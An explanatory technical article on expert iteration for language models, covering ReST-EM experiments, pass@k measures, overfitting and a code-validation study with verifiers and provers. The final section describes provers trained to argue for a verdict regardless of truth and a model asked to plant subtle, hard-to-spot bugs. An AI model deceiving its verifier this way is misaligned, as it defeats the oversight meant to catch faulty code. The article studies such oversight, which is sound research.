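# Stabilised expert iteration for language models on tasks with checkable answers

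## How expert iteration works and how it is measured

Expert iteration trains a language model on its own successful attempts at a task. The model tries each problem many times, an automatic check picks out the successful attempts, and fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) makes similar attempts more likely. The process then repeats with the newly trained model. It suits tasks where a computer can check the answers, such as programs that come with tests or mathematics problems with known answers. Over several rounds, however, the process can also make a model worse. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, encountered this problem while training a model to judge whether programs were correct. They addressed it with "stabilised" expert iteration, which uses label replacement. They replaced the model's own verdict with the true answer in a shrinking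 share of the training data.

### One round, step by step

Suppose a model is asked to write a program that adds up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. It writes ten programs. A checker, the automatic procedure that decides success, runs each one on the problem's unit tests, which are small inputs with known outputs, and three pass. Two of those are the same loop with different variable names, and the third is a one-line expression. The three passing programs go into the filtered set, each paired with the text of the problem, and the seven failures are discarded. Fine-tuning on this set makes the model more likely to produce the passing programs when it sees that text. In the next round the model might solve the problem in five of ten attempts, and those five programs would also become training data.

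Over a whole training set, a round runs like this:

1. The current model produces a fixed number of rollouts (complete attempts) for every training problem.
2. The checker marks each rollout as a success or a failure.
3. The successes form the filtered set. Many versions remove near-duplicates here, or cap the number of solutions per problem.
4. Fine-tuning on the filtered set produces a new model.
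5. The new model goes back to step 1, usually until accuracy stops rising.

Step 4 fine-tunes the model to maximise the average of r(x, y) · log p(y | x), where r(x, y) is 1 if answer y to problem x passes the check and 0 if it fails, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) derives this objective from a general statistical method called expectation-maximisation. Because r is zero for every failure, a failed program has no influence on the model, not even as an example of what to avoid. A problem on which all ten attempts fail therefore contributes nothing to training. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that its loop stopped improving for this reason, once the model no longer solved any new training problems.

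Easy problems, in contrast, are overrepresented in the filtered set. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give three programming problems that their model Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. On average, 64 attempts at each would produce about 58, 11 and 0.3 passing programs, so the easiest problem would supply more than four fifths of the training data. For this reason, Singh and colleagues, who sampled 64 programs per coding problem, kept at most ten per problem.

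Step 4 can either continue from the last round's model or restart from base, which means fine-tuning the original model afresh on the newest data. Zelikman and colleagues restarted to avoid overfitting. Hammond and Adam-Day also restarted, but trained on the rollouts of all earlier rounds. *Echo Chamber* (2025) follows the usual method on a small scale. It trains a 150-million-parameter model for three rounds, restarting each time, using 64 candidate solutions, with no duplicates, for each problem in GSM8K (a set of school mathematics questions).

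The checker can test for more than a correct answer. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) applies the loop to language agents that had begun leaking their private reasoning into their visible output. Its filter discarded 34% of fresh rollouts for such leaks. After fine-tuning on the rest, the share of rollouts with leaked reasoning, measured with a broader detector, fell from 61% to 26%, and correctness on the training scenarios rose from 64% to 74%. No language model acted as a judge at any stage.

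### From tree search to sampling

The name "expert iteration" comes from work on Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board of hexagons. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a program to play Hex by pairing an apprentice with an expert. The apprentice is a neural network that proposes a move immediately. The expert is a tree search that simulates 10,000 continuations before choosing a move, so it plays better but far more slowly. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to generate positions, the expert finds a strong move for each position, and a new apprentice learns to imitate those moves.

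The new apprentice then guides the search, so the expert improves as well. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of games against the plain search, while doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion Hex program, when both used 10,000 iterations per move. AlphaGo Zero, which reached state-of-the-art play at Go, was an independent version of the same algorithm with roughly 100,000 times the training computation. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes the method as approximate policy iteration, an older family of algorithms in which a program alternates between finding improvements to its current behaviour and learning them.

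Most language-model versions have no search tree. Fried (2025), in *Learning from [code-related] feedback*, a lecture on code generation, describes the expert as the current language model plus the pass-or-fail result of running its programs. This expert is much weaker, because tree search can find good moves that the network would hardly ever have proposed, whereas a checker can only select from what the model already writes now and then. If three programs in ten pass, perfect imitation of the passing ones would multiply the success rate on that problem by 10/3, but if none ever pass, the model has nothing to imitate.

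Progress on hard problems then has to come from practice on easier ones. For example, when Zelikman and colleagues trained a model to add numbers, it generally did badly on sums of a given length until it had become good at sums one digit shorter. One exception to the sampling-only pattern is *Towards Self-Improving Language Models for Code Generation*, which keeps a search guided by a neural network and starts from small, randomly initialised models with no human-written code.

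The main early variants for language models appeared within a year and a half of each other. Zelikman and colleagues sampled one attempt at each question, kept the reasoning if the final answer was right, and gave the model the correct answer as a hint on the questions it had missed. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) sampled several responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest score from a learned reward model. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) ran a single round with 100 samples per question and called the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or RFT. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) sampled a large batch of machine translations once, then fine-tuned on it several times, each time keeping only translations above a higher score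 threshold.

Two of these, RAFT and ReST, depend on learned scores, which can be wrong in ways that unit tests and known answers mostly aren't. The methods also differ in how they select responses. Picking the best of several always yields one training example per prompt, even when all the responses are poor, while a pass-or-fail check may yield none.

### Writing a solution and giving a verdict

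The model can also judge solutions instead of producing them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) distinguishes generation training, where the model solves a task, from verification training, where it decides whether a given solution is correct. Hammond and Adam-Day study code validation, a judging task in which the model reads a specification and a Python program and ends with "accept" or "reject". A model in this role is a verifier, and unlike a checker it can be mistaken. In code validation, the checker compares the verifier's verdict with the known label. *AgentV-RL* (2026) scores verdicts on mathematics solutions in the same way, with +1 for agreement with the label and −1 otherwise.

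A random verdict is right half the time, whereas a random program has almost no chance of passing a problem's unit tests, which average 7.7 per problem in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. Suppose a verifier works out the answer in 20 of 100 rollouts and guesses at random in the other 80. About 60 verdicts will be correct, about 40 of them by chance. Filtering keeps these lucky guesses, along with any irrelevant reasoning that preceded them.

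Zelikman and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem on multiple-choice questions with five options, where guessing at random scores 20% and simple word-similarity methods score about 30%. They warn that yes-or-no decisions "yield many poor rationales". Sampling with more randomness produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. One advantage of verdict tasks is that the correct output is a single word the experimenter already has. Label replacement is possible only because of this.

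### The measures

The most detailed measure is per-data-point accuracy, the share of repeated rollouts on one problem that end in the right answer. In the opening example it is 3/10. The ordinary accuracy that papers report is the average of this measure over all problems, and it hides how much accuracy varies between them. For example, Codex's accuracies of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 on three problems average about 0.36.

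For tasks where the model writes solutions, the usual companion is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. One could estimate it by drawing k answers and looking, but the result would be very noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k answers from the n contains only failures. For the ten programs of the example, n = 10, c = 3 and k = 2. There are C(10, 2) = 45 possible pairs, and C(7, 2) = 21 of them consist of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this number over its problems.

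Using the observed success rate of 0.3 to compute 1 − (1 − 0.3)² = 0.51 instead gives an estimate that is too low on average. This calculation is equivalent to drawing with replacement, so the same failed program can appear twice in a pair. Because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, random error in the estimate of p raises the average of that term. The two formulas agree at k = 1.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) restates two conditions for the better formula: the n samples must be independent draws from the model for the same prompt, and n should be reasonably large compared with k. With n = k = 10, the formula can only return 0 or 1 for any one problem. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples for values of k up to 100. Temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, also matters. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied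 attempts help when only one has to succeed. Comparisons of pass@k between rounds therefore need to hold the temperature fixed.

In expert iteration for language models, the "expert" is a model that gets k tries and a checker to pick the winning answer. Its score is pass@k, and the apprentice's score is pass@1. Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred, which leaves the apprentice plenty of room to improve by imitating the expert. Anthony and colleagues had already identified the gap between expert and apprentice as one of two things that set the speed of learning, along with how closely the new apprentice matches the expert.

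On verdict tasks pass@k misleads. Consider two useless verifiers on a set with equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, one that tosses a coin and one that always rejects:

| Verifier | Acceptance rate | Mean accuracy | pass@10 | Wrong in all ten rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Always rejects | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish them, and the coin's pass@10 is almost perfect. The acceptance rate, which is the share of all programs that the verifier accepts, does distinguish them. So does the last column, which shows a measure that Hammond and Adam-Day use. They sample ten rollouts for every test program and record how often the verifier is wrong in all ten. This equals 1 minus pass@10 and identifies errors that persist across repeated samples. But a coin scores almost perfectly on it, so it is only meaningful alongside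 mean accuracy.

The last measure is the train-test gap, which is accuracy on the training problems minus accuracy on held-out problems. If a model reaches 80% on the training problems and 55% on the held-out ones, the gap is 25 percentage points. A widening gap is a clear warning when held-out accuracy falls while training accuracy keeps rising, but it isn't bad in itself, because both may be rising.

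### Three failures with one name

Papers on self-training use "collapse" and "degradation" rather loosely. *R-Diverse* (2026), for example, says a rival self-play method "collapses" when its average score on mathematics benchmarks drops from 49.1 after round three to 42.9 by round five. Such a drop is a symptom that several different faults could produce. It also differs from a plateau. In *OptProver* (2026), a system for writing computer-checked proofs, the first round of expert iteration brought the largest gain and each later round brought a smaller one, but the scores kept rising.

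One fault of expert iteration is mode collapse, where a single answer takes over. In code validation that answer is mostly "reject", so the acceptance rate is the measure to track. Hammond and Adam-Day saw this collapse in a verifier working alone. Its acceptance rate started low and expert iteration lowered it further, which they attributed to fine-tuning only on rollouts with correct verdicts.

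A model can also lose variety among its correct solutions while it stays accurate. Yuan and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per training question from models of several sizes and counted how many correct ones used a different list of equations. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 53.3 correct solutions per question, 5.25 of them distinct, while one with 33 billion averaged 88.7 correct but only 2.78 distinct. Fine-tuning on these samples raised the smaller model's test accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%, but the larger model's barely changed, from 54.6% to 54.5%. Sampling with more randomness gave the larger model 4.77 distinct solutions, still fewer than the smaller model had. Pooling samples from four smaller models gave 12.84 per question, and training on those improved the larger model. A model that lacks variety has a good pass@1 but gains little at high k. This problem can affect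 some training methods more than others. In *ProofOptimizer* (2025), where models learn to shorten formal proofs, expert iteration gave better results for the best of 32 attempts, and online reinforcement learning (continual updates on fresh samples) did better on a single attempt.

The model can also overfit to the training problems, improving on questions it has practised but not on new ones, where it may even get worse. This is a risk because the loop returns to the same problems every round. Overfitting shows up in the train-test gap but not in pass@k on the training problems. It often occurs alongside loss of variety, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the large model's repetitive solutions to overfitting. The two problems still need different fixes, since more varied samples help with repetition, whereas a model that has memorised a small problem set probably needs more problems or fewer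 rounds. Singh and colleagues saw overfitting most clearly on a set of 2,342 introductory coding problems, where training accuracy kept rising in the second round while test accuracy fell.

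## The ReST-EM experiments on programming and mathematics problems

In 2023, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran one of the largest early tests of expert iteration on language models. They trained three versions of PaLM 2, Google's main language model at the time, on programming exercises and competition mathematics: PaLM 2-S, PaLM 2-S* (a variant for code) and the larger PaLM 2-L. They called the method ReST-EM because it simplifies ReST, Gulcehre and colleagues' method for machine translation, and follows from expectation-maximisation (EM). The method remains a common baseline, and later studies have rerun it on newer models. Those studies mostly confirm that the first round brings the largest gain, but they explain less clearly why later rounds sometimes do harm.

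### From a success probability to fine-tuning

With p(y | x) and r(x, y) defined as in the fine-tuning objective, the model's chance of solving problem x is

s(x) = Σ p(y | x) · r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Training should raise s(x), or equivalently its logarithm. Nobody can compute a sum over every possible program, so EM works on a lower bound instead.

To get the bound, bring in a second probability distribution over answers, q(y), which can be anything for now. Multiplying and dividing by it changes nothing:

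log s(x) = log Σ q(y) · [p(y | x) · r(x, y) / q(y)] ≥ Σ q(y) · log [p(y | x) · r(x, y) / q(y)]

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). EM raises the right-hand side in two alternating steps.

The E-step holds the model fixed and picks the q that makes the bound as high as possible. This q cannot give any weight to a failing answer, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Among the successful answers, the best choice keeps the model's own proportions:

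q(y) = p(y | x) · r(x, y) / s(x)

Suppose the model writes a correct loop with probability 0.2, a correct one-line program with probability 0.1, and an incorrect program otherwise. Then s(x) is 0.3, and q gives 2/3 to the loop and 1/3 to the one-liner. With this q, the bound equals log 0.3, which is log s(x). An even split would give only about log 0.28.

The M-step holds q fixed and changes the model. Only one part of the bound, Σ q(y) · log p(y | x), depends on the model, and maximising it is ordinary fine-tuning on answers drawn from q. Sampling from the current model and discarding the failures gives such answers. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, reach the same procedure by treating the model's written reasoning as the unknown quantity and the correct final answer as the observed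 one.

If both steps were exact, no round could lower the average of log s(x) over the training problems, because the E-step makes the bound equal to the current value and the M-step cannot lower it. Real training is inexact because it uses only a few dozen samples per problem. ReST-EM also starts each round's fine-tuning from the original model, so a round could in principle produce a worse model than the previous one. The guarantee covers only the training problems and does not imply that accuracy on new problems will rise.

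Unlike online reinforcement learning, ReST-EM takes all of a round's samples from one fixed model before that round's fine-tuning begins. Singh and colleagues separated the two steps because constantly resampling from a large model takes a lot of compute.

### Why easy problems need a cap

In the exact M-step, every solvable problem counts equally, because dividing by s(x) makes the weights in each q add up to 1. Singh and colleagues' written training objective omits this division. Each successful sample then counts the same, so a problem the model solves 90% of the time has nine times the influence of one it solves 10% of the time.

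Omitting the division is not quite a mistake, because fine-tuning then still raises a lower bound on the average success rate, but it keeps the bias towards easy problems. With the division, fine-tuning raises a lower bound on the average of log s(x), where going from 1% to 2% on a problem counts as much as going from 40% to 80%.

The cap on solutions per problem roughly corrects the imbalance between easy and hard problems. The mathematics experiments drew 32 samples for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition questions with known answers. The programming experiments drew 64 samples for each of the 2,342 introductory problems in APPS and checked them against its test cases. Both used a temperature of 0.7 and a cap of 10. With 64 samples, a problem with a success rate of 0.9 yields about 58 correct programs, and one with a success rate of 0.1 yields about 6. The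 cap reduces the 58 to 10, so the easy problem has less than twice the weight of the hard one. A problem with a success rate of 0.01 has a 53% chance of yielding no correct program, which the cap cannot correct.

Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) later measured this imbalance in *AdaSTaR* by counting how often each question entered the training data over ten rounds of a similar loop on school science questions. Hard questions appeared once or twice and easy ones 10 to 13 times. The imbalance persisted across six datasets, where 91% of the questions in the most-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later, and 72% of those in the least-trained quarter were still in theirs.

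When Koh and colleagues deliberately favoured hard questions, however, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning rose by 9% on average, as graded by GPT-4o. Their final method therefore mixes in easier questions while the model is weak. It had the best test accuracy on all six datasets and used 58.6% less computation, on average, than the most accurate competing method. Yao and colleagues instead vary the number of samples per problem, based on the problem's acceptance rate and the size of its training gradients. They report training two to four times as fast as when every problem gets the same number of samples.

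### More rounds and the train-test gap

The first round of ReST-EM worked well on both tasks. Over the whole procedure, test accuracy on MATH rose by 5.94 percentage points for PaLM 2-S and 6.34 for PaLM 2-L. On APPS it rose by 5.6 points for PaLM 2-S* and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L. The larger model gained slightly more on both tasks, whereas the largest model in Yuan and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics barely improved.

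The model's own solutions also made better training data than human ones. Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 MATH questions for which they had at least one correct sample, and fine-tuned on either one human solution or one randomly chosen model solution per question. The model solutions gave higher test accuracy, so the advantage does not depend on having many solutions per question. They suggest this may be because the model's own solutions are closer to what it would normally write.

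Training accuracy rose about linearly with the number of rounds on both tasks, but test accuracy did not keep pace after the first round. On MATH, PaLM 2-L's test accuracy rose only slightly, reaching 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, PaLM 2-S*'s test accuracy fell in the second round, as mentioned earlier, and training beyond the first round also lowered its scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark by Chen and colleagues that was not used in training.

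Singh and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to a small set of training problems, and they note that APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH. The APPS results do look like overfitting, but comparing them with MATH cannot show that the number of problems caused it, because the two curves come from different models on different tasks, with different checkers. Unit tests sometimes pass a program that fails on other inputs, so a model trained on such programs could get better at passing the training tests without getting better at programming.

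Noise is another possible explanation. In a one-round experiment on MATH, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly lower accuracy than training on 2,000, which the team took as a sign of variance in fine-tuning. Repeated runs were too expensive. The fall on HumanEval does not rule out noise, since one unlucky fine-tuning run would lower both scores.

Evidence from online reinforcement learning also complicates the small-dataset explanation. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a model trained on a single problem reached its maximum training accuracy within 100 steps, yet its average test score rose another 3.4% by step 1,540. With about 1,200 problems, test performance started to drop before training accuracy had levelled off. A tiny problem set therefore doesn't always prevent generalisation. But an online method trains on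 fresh samples at every step, while ReST-EM fine-tunes on a stored set, which is easier to memorise, so the explanation remains plausible for APPS. Testing it would require several rounds on subsets of different sizes from the same task, and the size experiment on MATH covered only one round.

Singh and colleagues also tested collecting more data in a single round instead of running more rounds. They collected three times as many solutions per MATH problem from the original PaLM 2-L and fine-tuned it once. It scored 40.3%, compared with 41.9% after three ordinary rounds. The difference is small for a single run, but a later study found the same pattern. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran ReST-EM on three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, using medical exam questions (MedQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). They compared drawing 10 samples per question in each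 round with drawing 30 in a single round. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Model and task | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | One round, 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MedQA | 38.10 | 41.63 | 42.81 | 45.48 | 42.42 |
| 3B, MedQA | 49.02 | 55.22 | 56.25 | 56.48 | 54.60 |
| 7B, MedQA | 62.45 | 64.18 | 65.28 | 65.28 | 64.89 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 63.99 | 69.75 | 74.45 | 75.13 | 71.19 |
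| 3B, GSM8K | 77.18 | 83.95 | 85.13 | 86.04 | 83.55 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 83.93 | 88.17 | 90.22 | 89.99 | 87.87 |

Three rounds beat the single large round in all six cases. On average, tripling the samples added 0.3 points to the first round's result, while two further rounds added 2.6. This is likely because the improved model solves problems that the original model almost never solved, and extra samples from the original model cannot supply those solutions.

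The first round brought the largest gain every time, as it did for PaLM 2, and there was no decline like the one on APPS. The Qwen training sets average about 8,100 questions, close to the size of MATH, so the lack of a decline is consistent with the small-dataset explanation but does not test it. One difference in the set-up is that Zhong and colleagues began with 1,000 worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and kept them in the training data in every round, which may itself have steadied the training.

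Related methods also tend to level off early. In *EvoCoT* (2025), which trains models by reinforcement learning on self-generated reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 51.2 to 53.5 and then slipped to 52.9 in the third round. Llama 3.1-8B improved slightly in the first round and then declined. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), by contrast, describes consistent improvement over four rounds, each of which added new difficult prompts. Adding prompts would be a natural remedy if a limited supply of problems caused the levelling off, but every round also included reinforcement learning, and the report does not isolate the effect of the new prompts.

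### Restarting from base

ReST-EM restarts from the base model in every round, whereas the older ReST continued from the last round's model. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on PaLM 2-S*. Accuracy was similar on APPS, the task the model had trained on, but restarting from the base model gave substantially better transfer to HumanEval, a related benchmark.

Restarting from the original model keeps each new model only one fine-tuning run away from it, so the new model has less opportunity to lose general abilities. PaLM 2 models trained this way showed no major loss on any of the 23 varied reasoning tasks in Big-Bench Hard. But the training data still come from the latest model, so any narrowness in its solutions carries over. The decline on APPS happened despite restarts, so restarting does not close the train-test gap.

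Many later projects restart from the original model each round without testing whether this helps. *RefineCoder* (2025), which repeatedly refines a set of coding examples, does so "to prevent overfitting" and cites earlier practice. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (Salemi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared one round of self-training from the base version of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with one round from a version already fine-tuned on generated reasoning. On average, the model that started from the fine-tuned version scored only 96% as high as the other. This supports restarting, but only weakly for programming, since the task was writing emails and reviews in a user's style and another language model assigned the scores.

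Results from Zhong and colleagues are closer to the original finding about transfer. Some of their experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and started each round from the previous round's model. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on GSM8K with one standard DPO method, its GSM8K accuracy stayed at about 91–92% over three rounds. But the training steadily lowered its accuracy on the medical questions, which it had not trained on, from 52.6% after the first round to 41.3% after the third.

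Continuing from the last model does not always cause such damage. Zhong and colleagues' own method also continued from the last model, and its accuracy on the same medical questions stayed at about 53.5% throughout. Its training data differed because the method recovered extra solutions to hard questions from failed attempts, by cutting off the reasoning where it first reached the right answer, and removed solutions with repetitive reasoning. Better data may therefore provide some of the benefit of restarting.

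*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) takes a middle course between restarting and continuing by generating the training data with a slowly moving average of recent models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Gemma 4 E2B started at 37.5, reached 47.7 after seven rounds, then settled at about 46. When the latest model generated the data instead, the score was 38.1. The method trains without outside data, so it needs more protection against accumulating errors than a loop with unit tests does.

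### Which problems improve

The fine-tuned PaLM 2-L had a higher pass@k than the original at every k that Singh and colleagues tested, though the advantage was usually largest at k = 1. Fine-tuning therefore did not merely concentrate the model on a few solutions, which would have raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large k. Accuracy on MATH under majority voting, which takes the most common of 64 sampled answers, rose from 44.02% to 48.82%. The fine-tuned model still had a considerable gap between pass@1 and pass@k at large k, and the team doubted that ReST-EM alone would close it.

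They also grouped the MATH questions by the original model's success rate. Accuracy rose in all four groups, and the largest gains came on questions that the model had solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Questions below 25% gained less. Easy questions have little room to improve, and very hard ones supply few examples or none. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, even the 7-billion-parameter model found no correct solution in ten attempts for more than 500 of its medical training questions. (How accuracy changes by difficulty under GRPO is a separate matter.)

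Average accuracy within a group can still hide problems on which the model got worse. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen3-8B's accuracy on each problem before and after three rounds of self-training on mathematics problems, sampling 128 answers per problem at each stage. They also ran the same evaluations on a copy of the model without self-training, to see how many problems would appear to change from sampling noise alone.

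The control turned out to be necessary. A common test for new abilities counts the problems on which the original model had no correct answer and the trained model has at least one. The untrained copy passed this test on 7 of 25 competition problems between two evaluations, in each case because of a single lucky answer. Chance also affects the low-success group in any study, because some problems are in it only through bad luck in the first set of samples.

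Xu and colleagues then pooled 1,408 samples per problem from the original model and found 22 competition problems that it had solved at most five times. Three forms of self-training improved results on zero to two of these problems, while training on solutions from a stronger model improved results on 8 to 11. On a separate set of 1,163 problems, 88 to 106 went from mostly right to mostly wrong after training, compared with 8 for an untrained model. These problems were selected to be near the boundary between solved and unsolved, so the rate would be lower on an ordinary test set.

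These results fit the weaker gains that Singh and colleagues saw on very hard questions. They don't contradict the pass@k result, because average pass@k can rise while the model gets worse at individual problems. But they make it doubtful that rounds of this kind can help much with problems the model almost never solves. The training runs were small, with only 256 problems per round, so a longer run might achieve more.

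### Self-training on code since 2023

These results depend heavily on the unit tests. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code models on their own programs for five rounds without testing whether the programs were correct. They tried keeping every program, keeping only those that compiled, filtering by length and repetition, and letting the model score its own work. Every version scored lower at the end than at the start. On HumanEval+, which adds further tests to HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B fell from 37.2% to 4.3% with no filter, 9.8% with the compilation filter and 12.2% when filtering by its own scores.

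With the compilation filter, about 90% of the accepted programs ran in the last round, compared with 33% without it. But a program can run and still give the wrong answer. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unit tests, since Song and colleagues also continued from the previous round's model instead of restarting. Still, the fall from 37% to 4% is much larger than the modest decline on APPS.

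Loops that teach a model to write tests as well as programs have done better. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 on both tasks over several rounds, and the model improved in each round. The average relative gain was 19.63% for writing programs and 17.49% for writing tests.

The closest later counterpart to the APPS experiment is in *ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025). The training set had 6,945 programming problems, about three times as many as Singh and colleagues had, and some came from APPS. One of the baselines, ReST-DPO, is essentially ReST-EM with DPO in place of ordinary fine-tuning. With ReST-DPO, Qwen3-8B's average score on six programming benchmarks rose from 50.3% to 52.3% in the first round and to 52.6% in the second. For three other models, the second round changed the average by 0.3 points or less. Scores again levelled off after one round, though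 without a clear decline.

Their own method, ReST-GRPO, keeps the sampling and filtering but changes what the model learns from the results. GRPO, the online method that compares each sample with others for the same prompt, learns nothing from a group in which every sample gets the same reward. Each round of ReST-GRPO therefore works as follows:

1. The current model writes several solutions to each training problem, and the reward is the share of unit tests that a solution passes.
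2. The method drops problem prompts on which the rewards barely vary.
3. For problems with at least one good solution, it takes the best one, cuts it off after some line and adds this opening to the prompt. The chance of cutting after line j is proportional to α^(j−1), with α below 1, so short openings are the most common.
4. GRPO trains the model on both the original prompts and the prompts with openings, and the next round continues from the resulting model.

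Giving the model the first few lines of a stored successful program helps with problems that it rarely solves. Suppose the success rate is 1% and GRPO draws eight samples, with a reward of 1 or 0. All eight will fail in about 92% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. If the opening lines raise the success rate to 30%, about 94% of groups will contain both successes and failures. The model also has to write the remaining lines itself, whereas in ReST-EM it would imitate the stored program.

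With this method, Qwen3-8B reached 60.4% after one round and 65.5% after two, compared with 56.6% and 59.0% for ordinary GRPO. About half of the total gain came from one benchmark of 500 APPS problems, where accuracy rose from 11.8% to 56.5%. In shorter controlled runs, the filtering and the openings each helped a little, and combining them worked best. On the APPS problems, ordinary GRPO scored 18.0%, compared with 19.3% with filtering, 19.0% with openings and 20.7% with both.

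The second half of ReST-RL leaves the language model unchanged and brings back the tree search used in the original expert iteration. A separate value model learns to estimate how likely a partial program is to succeed, and the search uses these estimates to choose which continuations to explore. This raised accuracy on the APPS problems from 56.5% to 64.2%. The search runs only when the language model answers a question, so the language model does not train on its results.

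ReST-DPO's poor results are only weak evidence against ReST-EM. DPO learns from pairs of answers, which ReST-EM does not, and Zhoubian and colleagues used the same very low learning rate for every method, which may have suited some better than others. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that training only on correct samples can be competitive with GRPO. The ReST-DPO result does provide a second case, on newer models and a larger set of programming problems, in which almost all of the benefit of self-training came in the first round.

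## Training a model to judge code, and its drift towards rejection

Hammond and Adam-Day used a training loop similar to the one in the ReST-EM experiments, but to train a model to judge programs rather than write them. In some of their set-ups, the model accepted fewer and fewer programs as training went on and rejected many correct ones.

The aim was to find out whether a weak but trusted model can check code with the help of a stronger model that may be trying to mislead it. The idea comes from interactive proofs in complexity theory, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover. Under suitable assumptions, the verifier can settle problems it could not solve alone, with only a small risk of accepting a false claim.

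### The programs

The programs come from APPS, which has 10,000 problems at three levels of difficulty, about 232,000 human-written solutions and about 132,000 test cases. For each problem, Hammond and Adam-Day drew two human solutions and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, insert a bug into one of them. They asked the model for a bug that was as hard to spot as possible and made the program fail on a small fraction of inputs. They also told it to avoid simple syntax errors and keep the formatting and variable names the same. They kept an altered program only if it was still valid Python and failed at least one of the problem's tests. Otherwise, they tried again with another human solution. They removed all comments from the programs.

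This gave them 4,877 problems, each with one correct and one buggy program. The median edit distance was seven, so in at least half of the pairs the two programs differed by seven or fewer single-character edits. The team used 90% of the data for training and 10%, about 975 programs, for testing. With that many test programs, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so small differences between methods could be noise.

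The label for wrong programs is more reliable than the label "correct", because a failed test proves that a program is wrong, whereas "correct" depends on the human solutions in APPS being right.

### The verifier and the provers

GPT-4o-mini also acted as the verifier, and the larger GPT-4o acted as the provers. A prover argues for a particular verdict, whether or not it is correct, in messages of at most 150 words. Hammond and Adam-Day compared a verifier working alone with five protocols, which set who may say what and when. The first three below come from earlier work, and the last two are their own.

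- In adp (short for "abstract decision problem"), one prover sends a single message and the verifier then decides.
- In debate, two provers argue for opposite verdicts over several turns, and the verifier sides with one of them.
- In mac (Merlin-Arthur classifier), the verifier gets one message from either a helpful or an unhelpful prover, without knowing which.
- In nip, the verifier questions a single prover, which argues for acceptance, over several turns.
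- In mnip, the verifier questions two provers with the same goal. They cannot talk to each other during the questioning, so the verifier can compare their answers.

The solo verifier gives its verdict without dialogue. In nip, the verifier's prompt says the program might look correct at first but has a 50% chance of containing a subtle bug. It also says the prover will argue for acceptance regardless of the truth.

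In one nip dialogue recorded after training, the program had to find the stretch of an array with the largest product. The verifier asked how the code broke ties, handled negative values, updated the running product and treated an array of one element. The prover answered each question reassuringly, and the verifier accepted. The verifier could not run the program, so it had to rely on its own reading of the code and on what the prover told it.

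### Eight rounds of training

Hammond and Adam-Day trained the verifier and the provers for eight rounds through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A round works as follows:

1. The current models produce rollouts on a tenth of the dataset, or roughly 900 programs.
2. The verifier's filtered set gains the rollouts in which its verdict matched the label. A prover's filtered set gains the rollouts in which it received a positive reward, which in nip means that the verifier accepted the program.
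3. Fine-tuning starts again from the original models and uses the successes from all rounds so far.

If the tenths do not overlap, each program appears in only one round, so the model has much less opportunity to memorise particular programs than in ReST-EM, where every round reuses the same problems. Accumulating the data should also slow any change in behaviour, because by the eighth round only about an eighth of the training rollouts come from the latest model.

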